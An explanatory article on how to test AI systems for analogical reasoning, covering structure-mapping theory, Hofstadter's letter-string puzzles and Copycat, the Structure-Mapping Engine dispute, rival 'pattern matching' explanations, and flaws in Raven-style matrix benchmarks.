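# Testing whether an AI system reasons by analogy

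## What analogical reasoning is and what a test of it can claim

Analogical reasoning means applying a pattern of relations from one situation to another. *Analogy* (Gentner, 2025) defines an analogy as a similarity in which the same system of relations holds across different sets of elements, whether or not those elements are alike. A teacher uses an analogy to explain electric current as flowing water, and a lawyer uses one to argue from an earlier case. Historians of science find analogical reasoning throughout the work of Kepler and Maxwell.

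Psychologists have long tested people's analogical reasoning with small puzzles and short stories. Since 2022, researchers have given AI systems the same kinds of problem, and they disagree about what the scores show. They disagree partly about facts, but much of the disagreement arises because they use "reasons by analogy" for several different claims and "pattern matching" for several different objections.

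### The solar system and the atom

*Structure-Mapping* (Gentner, 1983) works through the standard example in detail, the comparison "the hydrogen atom is like our solar system". The solar system is the source, the situation the analogy starts from, and the atom is the target, the situation it is applied to. The sun corresponds to the nucleus and a planet to an electron. A planet and an electron have almost nothing in common as objects, but they correspond because each goes around something heavier. Relational mapping means matching parts by the roles they play, regardless of what they look like.

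Surface similarity is likeness in objects, words or appearance that doesn't indicate shared relations. A sunflower looks like the sun, for example, but the resemblance doesn't help anyone learn astronomy. Surface and relational similarity can also occur together. If an astronomer reports that a star system in another galaxy is like ours, listeners will expect a yellow star as well as orbiting planets. Such cases can't distinguish a solver that follows relations from one that follows surface features, because both reach the same answer.

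Structure-mapping theory, which Gentner set out in the 1983 paper, gives rules for what carries over in an analogy. It separates attributes, which describe one object (the sun is yellow), from relations, which connect two or more (the planet revolves around the sun). Mapping drops the attributes and keeps the relations where possible. Relations that belong to a connected system take priority, a principle called systematicity.

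Systematicity explains an otherwise odd fact about the atom case. The sun is more massive than a planet, and it is also hotter. People carry the first relation over to the nucleus and electron and leave the second behind, though the two have exactly the same form. The reason is that mass is tied to the other relations in the system and temperature is not. For a planet of mass *m* and a sun of mass *M* at distance *R*, with accelerations *a* and *A*,

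F = G·m·M / R² = m·a = M·A

so the lighter body accelerates more. Make the planet the heavier of the two and the sun would have to circle the planet. In the atom an electrical force takes the place of gravity, with charges in place of masses in the first expression, and the same dependencies hold between force, distance, mass and motion. Temperature appears in neither set of equations.

Donvito and Lieto (2026), in *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy*, formally state two further conditions on a mapping. First, each element of the source may match at most one element of the target, so the sun cannot match both the nucleus and the electron. Second, if a relation R(x₁, x₂) matches a relation R′(y₁, y₂), then x₁ must match y₁ and x₂ must match y₂. For example, if "planet revolves around sun" matches "electron revolves around nucleus", then planet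 must match electron and sun must match nucleus.

These rules depend only on the form of the relations, not on what the objects are, which makes the theory useful to a tester. A solver that used only these rules would do as well with strange objects as with familiar ones. People at best come close to this. Gentner's 2025 survey lists as an established finding that mapping is easier when corresponding objects look alike and harder when similar-looking objects play different roles.

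*LLMs as Models for Analogical Reasoning* (Musker, Duchnowski and colleagues, 2024) points out a known gap in the theory, which assumes that someone has already described both situations as lists of relations. Finding the right description is often most of the work of making an analogy. The Structure-Mapping Engine, a program built on the theory, has the same gap. Copycat, a program for letter puzzles, was an early attempt to close it.

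### From remembering a source to checking the result

Using an analogy takes several steps, and a solver can fail at any of them. The first is retrieval, in which someone puzzling over the atom (the target) has to think of the solar system (the source). The second is mapping, which matches the sun to the nucleus and the planets to the electrons. Next, the solver draws an inference by carrying over to the target something known only about the source. If attraction makes the planets revolve, and the nucleus attracts the electron, then perhaps that attraction makes the electron revolve.

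Because the inference is only a "perhaps", the last step is to check it. Gentner gives three criteria. The inference must be structurally consistent and must not contradict what the solver already knows about the target. If the solver has a goal, the inference should also be relevant to it. For example, planets move in ellipses and electrons do not, so the inference that electrons move in ellipses fails the check, but the rest of the analogy still holds.

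The order of these processes is partly for ease of explanation. Petersen, Stevenson and van der Plas (2025) stress in *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* that the processes depend on one another and can run at the same time. They also describe re-representation, in which the solver redescribes one situation to make it fit the other, for instance by treating the eight planets as a single group.

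Most tests of AI systems print the source and the target side by side, which removes retrieval from the task. A high score on such a test therefore doesn't show whether the system would have thought of the source unprompted, which people often fail to do.

### Three claims about one puzzle

The systems tested are mostly language models, which are programs trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word. Developers usually train them further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. None of this training targets analogy in particular, so Musker and colleagues think success would matter for psychology because it would mean that the ability can arise as a by-product of general learning. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out long intermediate steps before it answers.

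In a type of puzzle invented by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, the solver is told that abc changes to abd and must say what ijk changes to. Most people say ijl. The puzzle belongs to a toy domain, a small artificial world with few objects and rules, built to isolate one ability. Yet it has no single correct answer. Petersen and colleagues note that a solver may read the change literally, as "replace the last letter with d", and answer ijd. Anyone who scores ijl as right is therefore assuming which rule is the analogical one.

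Suppose a model answers ijl. Three claims might follow, and they need different evidence.

A capability claim is about which problems a system solves. For example, one might claim that a model gives the answer most people give on 90 per cent of puzzles of a certain type, under certain instructions. The evidence for such a claim is a score on a well-described set of problems. A single correct answer supports only a proof of concept, the weaker claim that the system can do something at least once under stated conditions.

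A process claim is about how the system reaches its answer. For example, it might state that the model matches a with i, b with j and c with k by their positions, finds that the last letter moved one step along the alphabet, and applies that step to k. The score does not establish this, because other processes can also produce ijl. Konigsberg (2026), in *Beyond Behavior*, argues that AI research neglects such questions because it adopted Alan Turing's 1950 proposal to judge machines by their outputs. Some recent work does address them directly. *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, for example, reports evidence from 2026 that models represent the structure of relations separately from the things related.

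A process claim also need not imply that the model works as people do. Musker and colleagues distinguish a "how-possibly" explanation, which shows one way a mind could do the task, from a "how-actually" explanation, which shows how human minds do it. The best models they tested matched people in several conditions but reacted differently to shuffled examples and irrelevant words, so they conclude that the models offer a how-possibly explanation but doubt that they offer a how-actually one. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias and the possibility of artificial cognition*, warn against dismissing a mechanism merely because it differs from ours.

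A general claim is that the capability or the process extends to domains that nobody tested, for example that a model that solves letter puzzles can also find the useful precedent in a legal archive. Psychologists would ask whether the test has construct validity, meaning whether it measures the wider ability it is named after. This is unsettled even for people. Gentner reports an ongoing dispute over whether human analogy is one general process or whether, for instance, causal and perceptual analogies need different processes.

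*Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), the paper that started the current debate, shows how easily claims about capability, process and generality can be confused. Webb, Holyoak and Lu compared OpenAI's GPT-3 with people (57 undergraduates in the letter-string part) and found that the model matched or beat the human average on several kinds of analogy problem. This is a well-supported claim about capability. They concluded that GPT-3 appeared to have an "emergent ability to reason by analogy", which most readers will take as a claim about process and generality as well.

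### What "pattern matching" might mean

Critics of such conclusions often reply that the model is only matching patterns. That phrase covers at least four explanations, each of which would produce the answer ijl without relational mapping. The explanations lead to different answers when the problem is changed in the right way.

| Rival explanation | Case that separates it from relational mapping | The rival predicts | Relational mapping predicts |
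|---|---|---|---|
| Recall of a seen item | Newly written puzzles, as hard as the published ones | Accuracy drops | Accuracy holds |
| Shortcut in the test | After many puzzles that advance the last letter: bcd changes to acd, what does ijk change to? | ijl | hjk |
| Surface similarity | Two candidate stories, one with the same characters and one with the same plot | The same characters | The same plot |
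| Narrow rule for familiar material | abc changes to abd, in an alphabet where l and m have swapped places; what does ijk change to? | ijl | ijm |

Recall is the simplest of these. Hofstadter's puzzles have been in print for decades, and a model's training text may well include them and their answers. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell distinguishes two versions of recall in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*. In data contamination, the test item itself was in the training text. In approximate retrieval, a term from Subbarao Kambhampati, the model pieces an answer together from similar items. Approximate retrieval is harder to rule out, because a new puzzle may still resemble old ones. It predicts that accuracy will decline gradually as problems become less similar to anything in the training text.

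A shortcut is a feature of a test that lets a solver find the right answer without the ability the test is meant to measure. Mitchell's example is Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oscar Pfungst showed that the horse failed whenever the questioner did not know the answer or stood out of sight, because it was relying on cues in the questioner's face. Such a flaw is in the test as much as in the solver, and an accuracy figure will never reveal it. Someone has to guess what the cue might be and remove it.

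Surface similarity explains little of a system's success on letter puzzles, but it is a serious alternative explanation when the material has meaning. *When Models Know More Than They Say* (2026) describes a benchmark of story analogies on which language models did well when surface and structure pointed to the same answer, and struggled when the analogy did not show on the surface. A system that relied on surface similarity would show the same pattern. People also find analogies harder when the surface doesn't reveal them, so a small drop in accuracy is weak evidence that a system relies on surface similarity. It would be stronger evidence if the system reliably chose the answer that only looks similar.

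The fourth rival explanation is that a model may have learned a real rule, such as "move to the next letter", but can apply it only to the ordinary alphabet. Such a model would solve puzzles that have never been published and still fail the one in the last row of the table. Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested for this by restating the same problems in unfamiliar material. On simple puzzles, people's accuracy stayed high with reordered alphabets and with symbols in place of letters, while the accuracy of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 fell sharply. *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (2025) found that the accuracy of Meta's Llama-3.1 70B fell further the more the alphabet differed from the memorised one. Those models are old now, and their scores tell us little about current systems, but the test can still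 distinguish a rule tied to the ordinary alphabet from reasoning by analogy.

None of these predictions is certain to hold, because a solver might map relations perfectly well and still fail by losing its place in an unfamiliar alphabet. Millière and Rathkopf call it a bias to overlook such side demands and treat every failure as evidence of a missing ability. The usual safeguard is a comprehension check, a separate question that tests whether the solver understands the unfamiliar material. Lewis and Mitchell asked their models which letter came next in the new alphabet, and the models mostly answered correctly. This makes it less plausible that the models failed because they lost their place, though giving the next letter when asked is easier than using it in the middle of a puzzle.

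### Is mapping itself pattern matching?

A deeper objection to contrasting analogical reasoning with pattern matching is that analogy itself involves recognising patterns. Someone who sees that a planet is to the sun as an electron is to the nucleus has recognised a pattern, so the fact that a model matches patterns does not show that it isn't reasoning by analogy.

Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, make a strong case of this sort. They replaced most content words in ordinary texts with nonsense and asked language models to translate the result back. Given such a passage about US federal law overriding state law, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro recovered the legal principle and the structure of the example, but changed the original's hearing-aid labels to cigarette labels. It got the objects wrong but the relations between them right, which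 is close to what structure-mapping theory requires. They conclude that pattern matching is an ingredient of intelligence, not an alternative to it.

Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, show that irrelevant details affect people's answers too. They gave 142 people and 46 language models short everyday scenarios in which one detail should make no difference. In one scenario, coffee is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the question is whether the coffee gets warmer or colder. About 79 per cent of people correctly said colder, but when stew replaced the coffee, fewer than 1 per cent said colder. People averaged 71 per cent over the whole test, compared with 90 per cent for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and 87 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.2. A second group of people tended to repeat their errors when asked the same questions again. Sensitivity to irrelevant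 content therefore can't show that a system is not really reasoning unless it shows the same about people.

The objection succeeds against the label, but it does not make the four rivals equivalent to relational mapping, because they still differ in which new cases they get right. A solver that matches roles treats coffee and stew alike, because the relation works the same way whatever fills its places. Philosophers call this property role-filler independence. A solver that matches the whole scene, including its contents, lacks this property. Studdiford and Lupyan rely on this difference themselves. They looked inside the models for components that responded to the relation in a scenario and others that responded to the scenario's contents, and found both. Switching off the content-sensitive components reduced the models' resemblance to human answers far more than switching off the relation-sensitive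 ones.

Their scenarios, however, require everyday knowledge of stoves and tables, and they distinguish these scenarios from analogy puzzles that can be solved by abstract inference alone. On Lewis and Mitchell's simple letter puzzles, scrambling the alphabet made little difference to how well people did. So the same people may match roles in one task and whole scenes in another. A model may do the same, so any claim about how it reasons has to specify the kind of problem the claim covers.

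## Choosing a task: letter-string puzzles

Letter-string puzzles are decades older than the language models now tested on them. In *The Copycat Project*, Hofstadter (1984) proposed them for Copycat, a program meant to make analogies the way people do. He regarded analogy as the driving force behind thought and expected reasoning, planning and language to grow out of it. He wanted to study analogy in a setting that involved little else.

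### Why letters

Hofstadter had spent years looking for ever smaller domains in which one could still ask what makes an analogy good. He compared the alphabet to the ideal gas of physics, which doesn't exist but has the main properties of real gases without their complications. For that reason, he thought the alphabet deserved a better name than "toy domain".

The domain consists of the 26 letters in alphabetical order. Their shapes don't matter, nor does the difference between vowels and consonants. The alphabet doesn't wrap around, so z has no successor. Letters can form three kinds of group: copies (aaa), forward runs (abc) and backward runs (cba). Hofstadter chose these because repetition and steady change turn up almost everywhere. Steady change, for example, appears in vision as motion along a line and in music as a scale.

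Letter-string puzzles require only the alphabet and a few ideas such as "next", "last" and "same", so a wrong answer is unlikely to come from ignorance about planets or electricity. A tester can also change one feature at a time, for example by doubling every letter, reversing a string or moving it to the end of the alphabet, and new puzzles are easy to make.

A drawback of letter-string puzzles is that results may depend on peculiarities of their small world. Forbus, Gentner and colleagues (1998), in *Analogy just looks like high level perception*, give the example of Blocks World, a toy domain that AI researchers used in the 1970s to study vision. Their programs started from perfect line drawings and assumed, for example, that every line was straight and ended at a clear corner. Many of those programs could not work anywhere else. Letter puzzles also leave out much of what makes analogy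 valuable to people, above all carrying ideas from a familiar field into an unfamiliar one.

### One change, several answers

Hofstadter shows the solver the change from abc to abd without describing it. He thinks saying "the c becomes a d" would spoil the puzzle, because finding a description is the solver's job. Many descriptions fit, and the table shows the results of applying five of them to three targets, where a single letter counts as a group of one.

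| Description of the change from abc to abd | ijk | iijjkk | xyz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the last letter with its successor | ijl | iijjkl | no answer |
| Replace the last group of equal letters with its successor | ijl | iijjll | no answer |
| Replace the third letter with its successor | ijl | iikjkk | no answer |
| Replace the last letter with d | ijd | iijjkd | xyd |
| Replace every c with d | ijk | iijjkk | xyz |

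The first three descriptions all turn ijk into ijl, so that answer doesn't show which of them a solver used. When Hofstadter gave people the puzzle with pqr in place of ijk, most quickly answered pqs. A few answered pqd, and even fewer left pqr unchanged. Each of these less common answers follows exactly from a description that fits the example, so the people who gave them applied their rules correctly.

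When a string has repeated letters, different descriptions of the change can give different answers. Hofstadter's version was aaabbbccc, for which he thought aaabbbddd was obviously the best answer, although it changes three letters and the example changed only one. To reach that answer, a solver has to match each letter of abc with a whole group instead of a single letter. The same step turns iijjkk into iijjll, while a solver who keeps to single letters will say iijjkl.

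The favoured description can't be applied to xyz, because z has no successor. Solvers can instead treat the alphabet as a circle (xya), replace z with its predecessor (xyy), change the next-to-last letter (xzz) or drop the z (xy). Hofstadter preferred a fifth answer, wyz. The string abc runs forwards from the first letter of the alphabet, and xyz, read from right to left, runs backwards from the last. The two are mirror images, so c corresponds to x. Since c moved one step further from a, x should move one step further from z, to w.

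Many people say xya. Hofstadter calls that creative too, and suggests that people borrow the idea from clocks and days of the week. Copycat could not give this answer, because its alphabet doesn't wrap around. A tester who accepts only wyz would therefore penalise a common human answer for breaking an unstated rule.

Hofstadter contends that no fixed rule, however elaborate, gives the best answer for every target. His further examples make this plausible. If abc changes to abd, cde could become cdf, by changing the last letter, or dde, by changing the c. Changing the last letter of aababc gives aababd, but someone who reads the string as a, ab, abc may well prefer a, ab, abcd, even though nothing in the change from abc to abd suggests lengthening a group.

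An answer key for letter puzzles therefore records which answers people prefer. The tester should report whose preferences these are and what instructions those people had. Hofstadter said he claimed no objectivity for his own rankings.

### How Copycat reaches an answer

Hofstadter and Melanie Mitchell, then his doctoral student, built Copycat in the years after the memo. The program starts with the three given strings in a workspace, a temporary store where it links letters, marks groups and tries out matches between strings.

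The Slipnet is a permanent store of the program's concepts, such as "successor", "rightmost" and "opposite", with links between related ones. A concept becomes active when the workspace contains an example of it, and it passes some of that activation to the concepts linked to it. Each concept also has a fixed depth, a number that represents how abstract it is. "Last letter of the alphabet" is deeper than "rightmost", which is deeper than the letter c. The program favours descriptions that use deep concepts.

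Small pieces of code called codelets do the work. One codelet might propose a link, another might check whether a group is worth marking, and another might break a structure up. They wait in a pool, and the program picks one at a time at random. Each has an urgency u, and the chance that codelet i runs next is

P(i) = uᵢ / (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ)

No central routine decides the order of events. A codelet with urgency 10 among 90 codelets with urgency 1 has a one-in-ten chance of running next. Promising ideas therefore advance faster on average, but weak ones are occasionally tried.

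The temperature is a number that controls how much disorder the program allows. It starts high and falls as the program's rating of its own structures improves. When the program reaches an impasse, the temperature may jump back up, and codelets then dismantle parts of the current description so that a new one can form.

Conceptual slippage means replacing a concept in a description with a neighbouring concept, such as "rightmost" with "leftmost". Activity in the Slipnet makes some slippages easier. For example, once "opposite" is active, the program more easily replaces any concept with its opposite. Deep concepts slip less easily than shallow ones.

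Hofstadter's memo follows an idealised run on xyz:

1. Codelets link neighbouring letters as successors, a to b to c and x to y to z. Others link abc with abd, joining a to a, b to b, and c to its successor d.
2. The successor links make it more urgent to look for runs, and codelets mark abc and xyz as forward runs.
3. Only the link from c to d records a difference, so the program builds its rule from that link. "The rightmost letter" is a short and fairly abstract description of c, which leads to the rule "replace the rightmost letter with its successor".
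4. The program matches a with x, b with y and c with z.
5. It applies the rule and fails, because z has no successor.
6. The failure concentrates activity on z. The concepts "first letter" and "last letter" are both active, because of a and z, and they are opposites. The letters a and z also stand at opposite ends of their strings. The program now matches the strings in reverse, a with z, b with y and c with x.
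7. "Rightmost" slips to "leftmost" and "successor" to "predecessor". The new rule turns xyz into wyz.
8. The program checks that abd and wyz correspond in the same reversed way, which they do.

In practice these stages overlap, and chance may lead another run to a different answer. The best way to describe xyz also depends on how abc changes. If abc changes to just c, the obvious answer for xyz is z, and the first, unreversed match is good enough. This dependence mattered a great deal in Hofstadter's dispute with other modellers of analogy.

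### Comparing Copycat's answers with people's

Because codelets run at random, Copycat has to solve each puzzle many times, and researchers compare its spread of answers with people's. By Hofstadter's criteria, as Forbus and colleagues report them, the program should often give answers that people find obvious and rarely give far-fetched ones. It should also rarely give elegant but subtle answers, but rate them highly. If solving one puzzle changes what people prefer on the next, the program's preferences should shift as well. In experiments published in 1996, Bruce Burns found that people's preferences do shift this way.

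The criteria are sensible, but Hofstadter thought that a tester could apply them through casual conversations with a handful of friends. He saw little point in modelling the average of many people when he wanted to understand exceptional minds. Forbus and colleagues reply that this method makes it hard to find out when one is wrong, and that people can't observe all of their own mental processes. Mitchell did compare people with Copycat in an initial experiment that she described in 1993. Forbus and colleagues call the results mixed.

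Copycat is therefore a proof of concept, showing that a mechanism of this kind can produce answers people like, including some surprising ones. Even if its answer frequencies closely matched people's, that wouldn't establish that it reaches those answers by the same process. To rate models of analogy, Donvito and Lieto use a stricter framework, which compares a model's errors and response times with people's and separately scores whether the model contains the mechanisms that a psychological theory describes.

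### The Structure-Mapping Engine

Brian Falkenhainer, Kenneth Forbus and Dedre Gentner built the Structure-Mapping Engine in the 1980s to carry out the mapping step of Gentner's theory. Its input is a pair of descriptions, each a list of statements. A much reduced version of the atom analogy might look like this:

- Source: attracts(sun, planet); revolves-around(planet, sun); the first causes the second.
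- Target: attracts(nucleus, electron); attracts(electron, nucleus); revolves-around(electron, nucleus).

The engine first pairs statements from the two lists, without using any information about the analogy's purpose. Generally, two relations can pair only if they have the same name. "Revolves-around" has one possible partner, but the attraction statement in the source has two. One pairing matches the sun with the nucleus, and the other matches it with the electron.

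The engine then removes pairings that break either of the two conditions given earlier: each element has at most one partner, and relations match only if their parts do. It merges the remaining pairings into larger mappings. The "revolves-around" pairing matches the planet with the electron and the sun with the nucleus, so it can merge with the first attraction pairing but not with the second. This produces one mapping that covers two relations and a competing one that covers only one.

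The engine then scores the mappings, favoring large, connected systems of relations, and the first mapping scores highest. Finally, the engine generates candidate inferences by carrying over statements that are connected to the mapping but missing from the target. Here, the candidate inference would be that the attraction causes the electron to revolve.

Trying every combination of pieces could take very long, so the engine merges them with a greedy method, adding compatible pieces as it goes. This is fast but doesn't guarantee the best possible mapping. The engine can also keep more than one mapping. Forbus and colleagues describe two pictures, one of a robot making repairs and one of a man repairing a robot. The engine produces one mapping that matches robot with robot and another that matches repairer with repairer. It usually ranks the second higher, as people do, though a rich enough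 likeness between the objects can reverse the order.

### The dispute over ready-made descriptions

In *High-level perception, representation, and analogy*, Chalmers, French and Hofstadter (1992) objected that such programs start after most of the work is done. They criticised traditional AI for using descriptions that people had written by hand, which skipped "high-level perception", their term for making sense of complex information at an abstract, conceptual level. Their examples included the Structure-Mapping Engine and BACON, a program that looked for scientific laws in data.

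The short atom example shows what they meant. Whoever wrote those lists left out sunspots, moons and the electron's charge, and used the single word "attracts" for both gravity and an electrical force. Those choices left little to discover. Chalmers and colleagues went further and claimed that nobody can separate perception from the rest of thinking, even in principle. They pointed to Copycat, which builds its description of a string partly in response to the other strings in the puzzle.

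Forbus and colleagues answered that the engine models mapping, and that they had never said it discovered the analogy between the atom and the solar system. Discovery would also require retrieving the solar system from memory. They added that the engine's inputs usually contain irrelevant statements and misleading possible matches, and that other programs sometimes write those inputs.

Their best example is Falkenhainer's program PHINEAS, which uses the engine as one component. In one case it received a description of how temperatures change when a hot brick goes into cold water. It had no theory of heat flow, so it searched its stored examples and selected one in which flowing liquid evens out two pressures. The engine matched pressure with temperature, and PHINEAS proposed a new process resembling liquid flow. To find a path for the heat, it used background knowledge that an immersed object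 touches the liquid. Finally, it ran a simulation to test whether the new theory explained the temperatures.

PHINEAS is good evidence against the claim that mapping is inseparable from extending descriptions. It alternates between the two, yet mapping remains a distinct component that researchers can study separately. Forbus and colleagues compare this with the lungs and the circulation, which depend on each other but are separate systems.

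Another of their examples shows why the complaint about hand-written descriptions is harder to dismiss. The engine cannot match louder(Fred, Gina) with bigger(Bruno, Peewee), because the relations have different names. It can match greater(loudness(Fred), loudness(Gina)) with greater(size(Bruno), size(Peewee)). A person who chooses the second wording has already noticed what the two situations have in common. Forbus and colleagues wanted programs to do more of this rewording themselves, and PHINEAS could already match some differently named relations if they belonged to a close common category. But the researchers acknowledged that the engine was not yet flexible enough to capture human analogy fully.

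They also turned the charge against Copycat. Its designers set every link in the Slipnet and every concept's depth by hand, so they decided in advance which concepts could slip into which. The reversal that leads to wyz relies on a link they had put between "first" and "last". Burns's (1995) review of Hofstadter's book *Fluid Concepts and Creative Analogies* mentions a similar possible criticism, that the designer writes the codelets beforehand. Copycat's "perception" also begins with typed characters, so it never has to recognise a letter from its shape. The program cannot learn from the puzzles it solves.

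Forbus and colleagues use a mixed puzzle to show how narrow the domain is. If abc changes to abd, should Mercury, Venus, Earth change to Mercury, Venus, Mars or to Mercury, Venus, Jupiter? The better answer is Mars, the next planet out. Copycat could not find it without a ready-made link between alphabetical order and distance from the sun, but the engine could find it from separate descriptions of the two orders. This is an advantage, though the engine would still need both descriptions in a form it can compare.

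Forbus and colleagues also counted what each program contained and what it built for one demonstration problem. Copycat's problem used the letter string ijk, and PHINEAS's was about heat.

| | Copycat | PHINEAS |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of relation and property available | 26 | 174 |
| General rules | 24 kinds of codelet and 41 permitted slippages | 64, plus 10 views and 9 physical processes |
| Objects in the problem | 9 | 11 |
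| Relations between them | 15 | 88 |

These numbers contradict the claim that programs built on the engine handle only tiny descriptions. They don't show how much of an answer the designers had put in, because people wrote PHINEAS's vocabulary too. But a large vocabulary that has to serve many problems is harder to tailor to one of them, which counts in PHINEAS's favour. On the main issue, each side was largely right about the other's program. The engine often received its descriptions from outside, while Copycat built its own from parts its designers had chosen for this kind of puzzle.

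### Names that promise too much

Labels make it easy to overlook what a designer supplied. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, McDermott (1976) warned AI researchers against naming parts of programs after mental abilities. A programmer who calls the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND" has assumed what he needs to show, and may mislead other people and himself. McDermott advised calling it "G0034" and seeing whether the programmer could still convince anyone that it understood something. Mitchell later used his phrase "wishful mnemonics" to name one of the fallacies she identified about AI, as *wishful mnemonics* (2023) recounts.

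*Truly Part of You*, from Read the Sequences, repeats another of his examples. A program may store the statement that happiness is a state of mind. If we rename "state of mind" as G1073, the program stores only that happiness is a G1073, which looks much less like knowledge.

The same exercise can be applied to the Structure-Mapping Engine by replacing "sun", "attracts" and every other word in the atom example with arbitrary codes, using the same code each time a word recurs. The engine will find the same mapping, because it only checks whether names are identical. Hofstadter similarly complained that labels such as "heat" and "water" gave the program no knowledge of heat or water. Forbus and colleagues accepted this for some of their examples and replied that Copycat's knowledge of letters is limited to their identity and order.

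Renaming undermines any claim that the program understood atoms, but it doesn't refute either program. Relational mapping is supposed to work whatever the objects are, so an engine that ignores their names may be working correctly.

### What a tester should record

Anyone who tests a system for analogy should write down what the designer supplied and what the system had to find. For the three programs in this dispute, the record would look roughly like this:

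| Program | The designer supplied | The program had to find |
|---|---|---|
| Copycat | The alphabet, the concepts and their depths, the permitted slippages, the kinds of codelet | Groups in the strings, a rule, a match between the strings, which slippages to use |
| Structure-Mapping Engine with hand-written input | Both descriptions, including the names of the relations | Which parts correspond and what to infer |
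| PHINEAS | A physical vocabulary, known laws, a store of explained examples, the new observation | A useful example, the mapping, a new process that explains the observation |

The record should also cover the wording and layout of the puzzle. Printing iijjkk as "ii jj kk" groups the letters for the solver, and an instruction to "change the last letter" reveals most of the rule. If the puzzle lists possible answers, the solver doesn't have to construct one. These choices don't invalidate a test, but each removes a step, so success no longer shows that the solver can do that step. For a language model, the record also has to include the training text. Nobody can list that text in full, but variant tests are one way to estimate how much of an answer came from it.

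## Choosing a task: matrix and grid puzzles

Raven's Progressive Matrices, which John Raven published in 1938, are an intelligence test without words. The solver sees a three-by-three grid of panels with the bottom-right one blank, and picks the missing panel from a list of candidates, usually eight. The two complete rows are the source of the analogy and the unfinished row is the target. AI researchers adopted the test from psychologists. Like letter-string puzzles, it requires almost no knowledge of the world, but several features of a panel can change at once.

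In coloured-grid puzzles, above all the ARC-AGI series, the solver constructs the answer instead of picking it. This difference greatly affects what we can conclude from a score.

### One matrix, four rules

Machine-made matrices follow a small stock of rules, which Camposampiero, Hersche and colleagues (2025), in *I-RAVEN-X*, list. Each rule governs one attribute of the objects, such as their shape, size, colour or number:

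- Constant: the value stays the same along a row.
- Progression: the value rises or falls by 1 or 2 at each step along a row.
- Arithmetic: the third value is the sum or the difference of the first two.
- Distribute three: every row contains the same three values, and their order shifts by one place from row to row.

The matrix below uses all four. Each panel holds one object, and numbers stand for its size and its shade of grey.

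| | First panel | Second panel | Third panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | triangle, size 1, shade 2 | square, size 2, shade 5 | circle, size 3, shade 7 |
| Row 2 | circle, size 3, shade 3 | triangle, size 4, shade 1 | square, size 5, shade 4 |
| Row 3 | square, size 2, shade 2 | circle, size 3, shade 6 | ? |

The third shade in each row is the sum of the first two. Row 1 has 2 + 5 = 7 and row 2 has 3 + 1 = 4, so the missing shade is 2 + 6 = 8. Sizes go up by one at each step, so the size after 2 and 3 is 4. Each row has one triangle, one square and one circle, and the order moves one place to the right each time, so the last panel has a triangle. Every panel has one object. The answer is a single triangle of size 4 and shade 8.

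The answer has shade 8, which no other panel in the matrix has, so a solver can't find it by copying a panel that looks about right. The solver has to notice that 7 is the sum of 2 and 5, just as 4 is the sum of 3 and 1, and apply the same relation to the last row. But it can work on one attribute at a time, so a solver that never notices the sums can still find the right shape, a triangle, and its size.

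### The flaw in RAVEN's answer lists

Training a neural network takes thousands of puzzles, far more than is practical to draw by hand. In 2019 Chi Zhang and colleagues released RAVEN, a large collection that a program generated from rules like these. The program also made seven wrong answers for each puzzle, each by changing one attribute of the right answer at random.

The middle column of this table applies that method to the matrix above. The right answer is candidate 4.

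| Candidate | RAVEN's method | I-RAVEN's method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | square, size 4, shade 8 | square, size 4, shade 3 |
| 2 | triangle, size 4, shade 3 | triangle, size 6, shade 8 |
| 3 | triangle, size 6, shade 8 | square, size 6, shade 8 |
| 4 | triangle, size 4, shade 8 | triangle, size 4, shade 3 |
| 5 | circle, size 4, shade 8 | square, size 6, shade 3 |
| 6 | triangle, size 2, shade 8 | triangle, size 4, shade 8 |
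| 7 | triangle, size 4, shade 6 | square, size 4, shade 8 |
| 8 | triangle, size 5, shade 8 | triangle, size 6, shade 3 |

For the eight candidates in the middle column, a solver can find the right answer without seeing the matrix by combining the most common value of each attribute. Six of the candidates are triangles, five have size 4 and six have shade 8.

This holds beyond the example. Two wrong candidates with the same wrong shade would be the same panel, so each wrong shade appears only once. If *k* of the seven wrong candidates differ from the right answer in shade, the right shade appears 8 − *k* times. It is therefore the most common shade unless all seven changes happen to fall on shade, and the same is true of size and shape. A program that only counts would score close to 100 per cent on such puzzles, against 12.5 per cent for random guessing. A neural network can learn to count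 without being programmed to, because training rewards whatever predicts the right candidate, and counting is easier to learn than four rules.

I-RAVEN, which Sheng Hu and colleagues published in 2021, keeps the matrices but generates the wrong answers differently. Its method, the attribute bisection tree, starts with the right answer and a copy with one attribute changed, say a square instead of a triangle. Copying both with a different size makes four candidates, and copying those four with a different shade makes eight. As the right-hand column of the table shows, every value appears in exactly four candidates, so counting values leads to a tie and doesn't single out the right answer (now candidate 6).

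RAVEN's flaw is a Clever Hans shortcut, which lets a solver find the answer without reasoning by analogy. An easy control is to show the solver the eight candidate answers without the matrix. If it still scores clearly above the 12.5 per cent expected by chance, the candidates alone give the answer away. This check is worth running on any multiple-choice test of analogy.

A balanced list still helps a solver who has understood only part of the puzzle. Working out the shape eliminates four candidates, and working out the size as well leaves two. A solver who fails at the arithmetic can then guess between those two and be right half the time.

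### Longer rows, wider ranges and noise

By 2025 I-RAVEN had two other weaknesses. Its puzzles and solutions were online, so language models could have been trained on them, and each rule involved only three small numbers. Camposampiero and colleagues made I-RAVEN-X to address both. Its rows can have ten panels instead of three, and each attribute can take up to 1,000 values instead of ten, so applying the arithmetic rule once may mean adding nine numbers. The puzzles are text, with each panel written as a few numbers in brackets, because models at the time did worse with pictures. Webb, Holyoak and Lu had likewise given GPT-3 matrices of digits.

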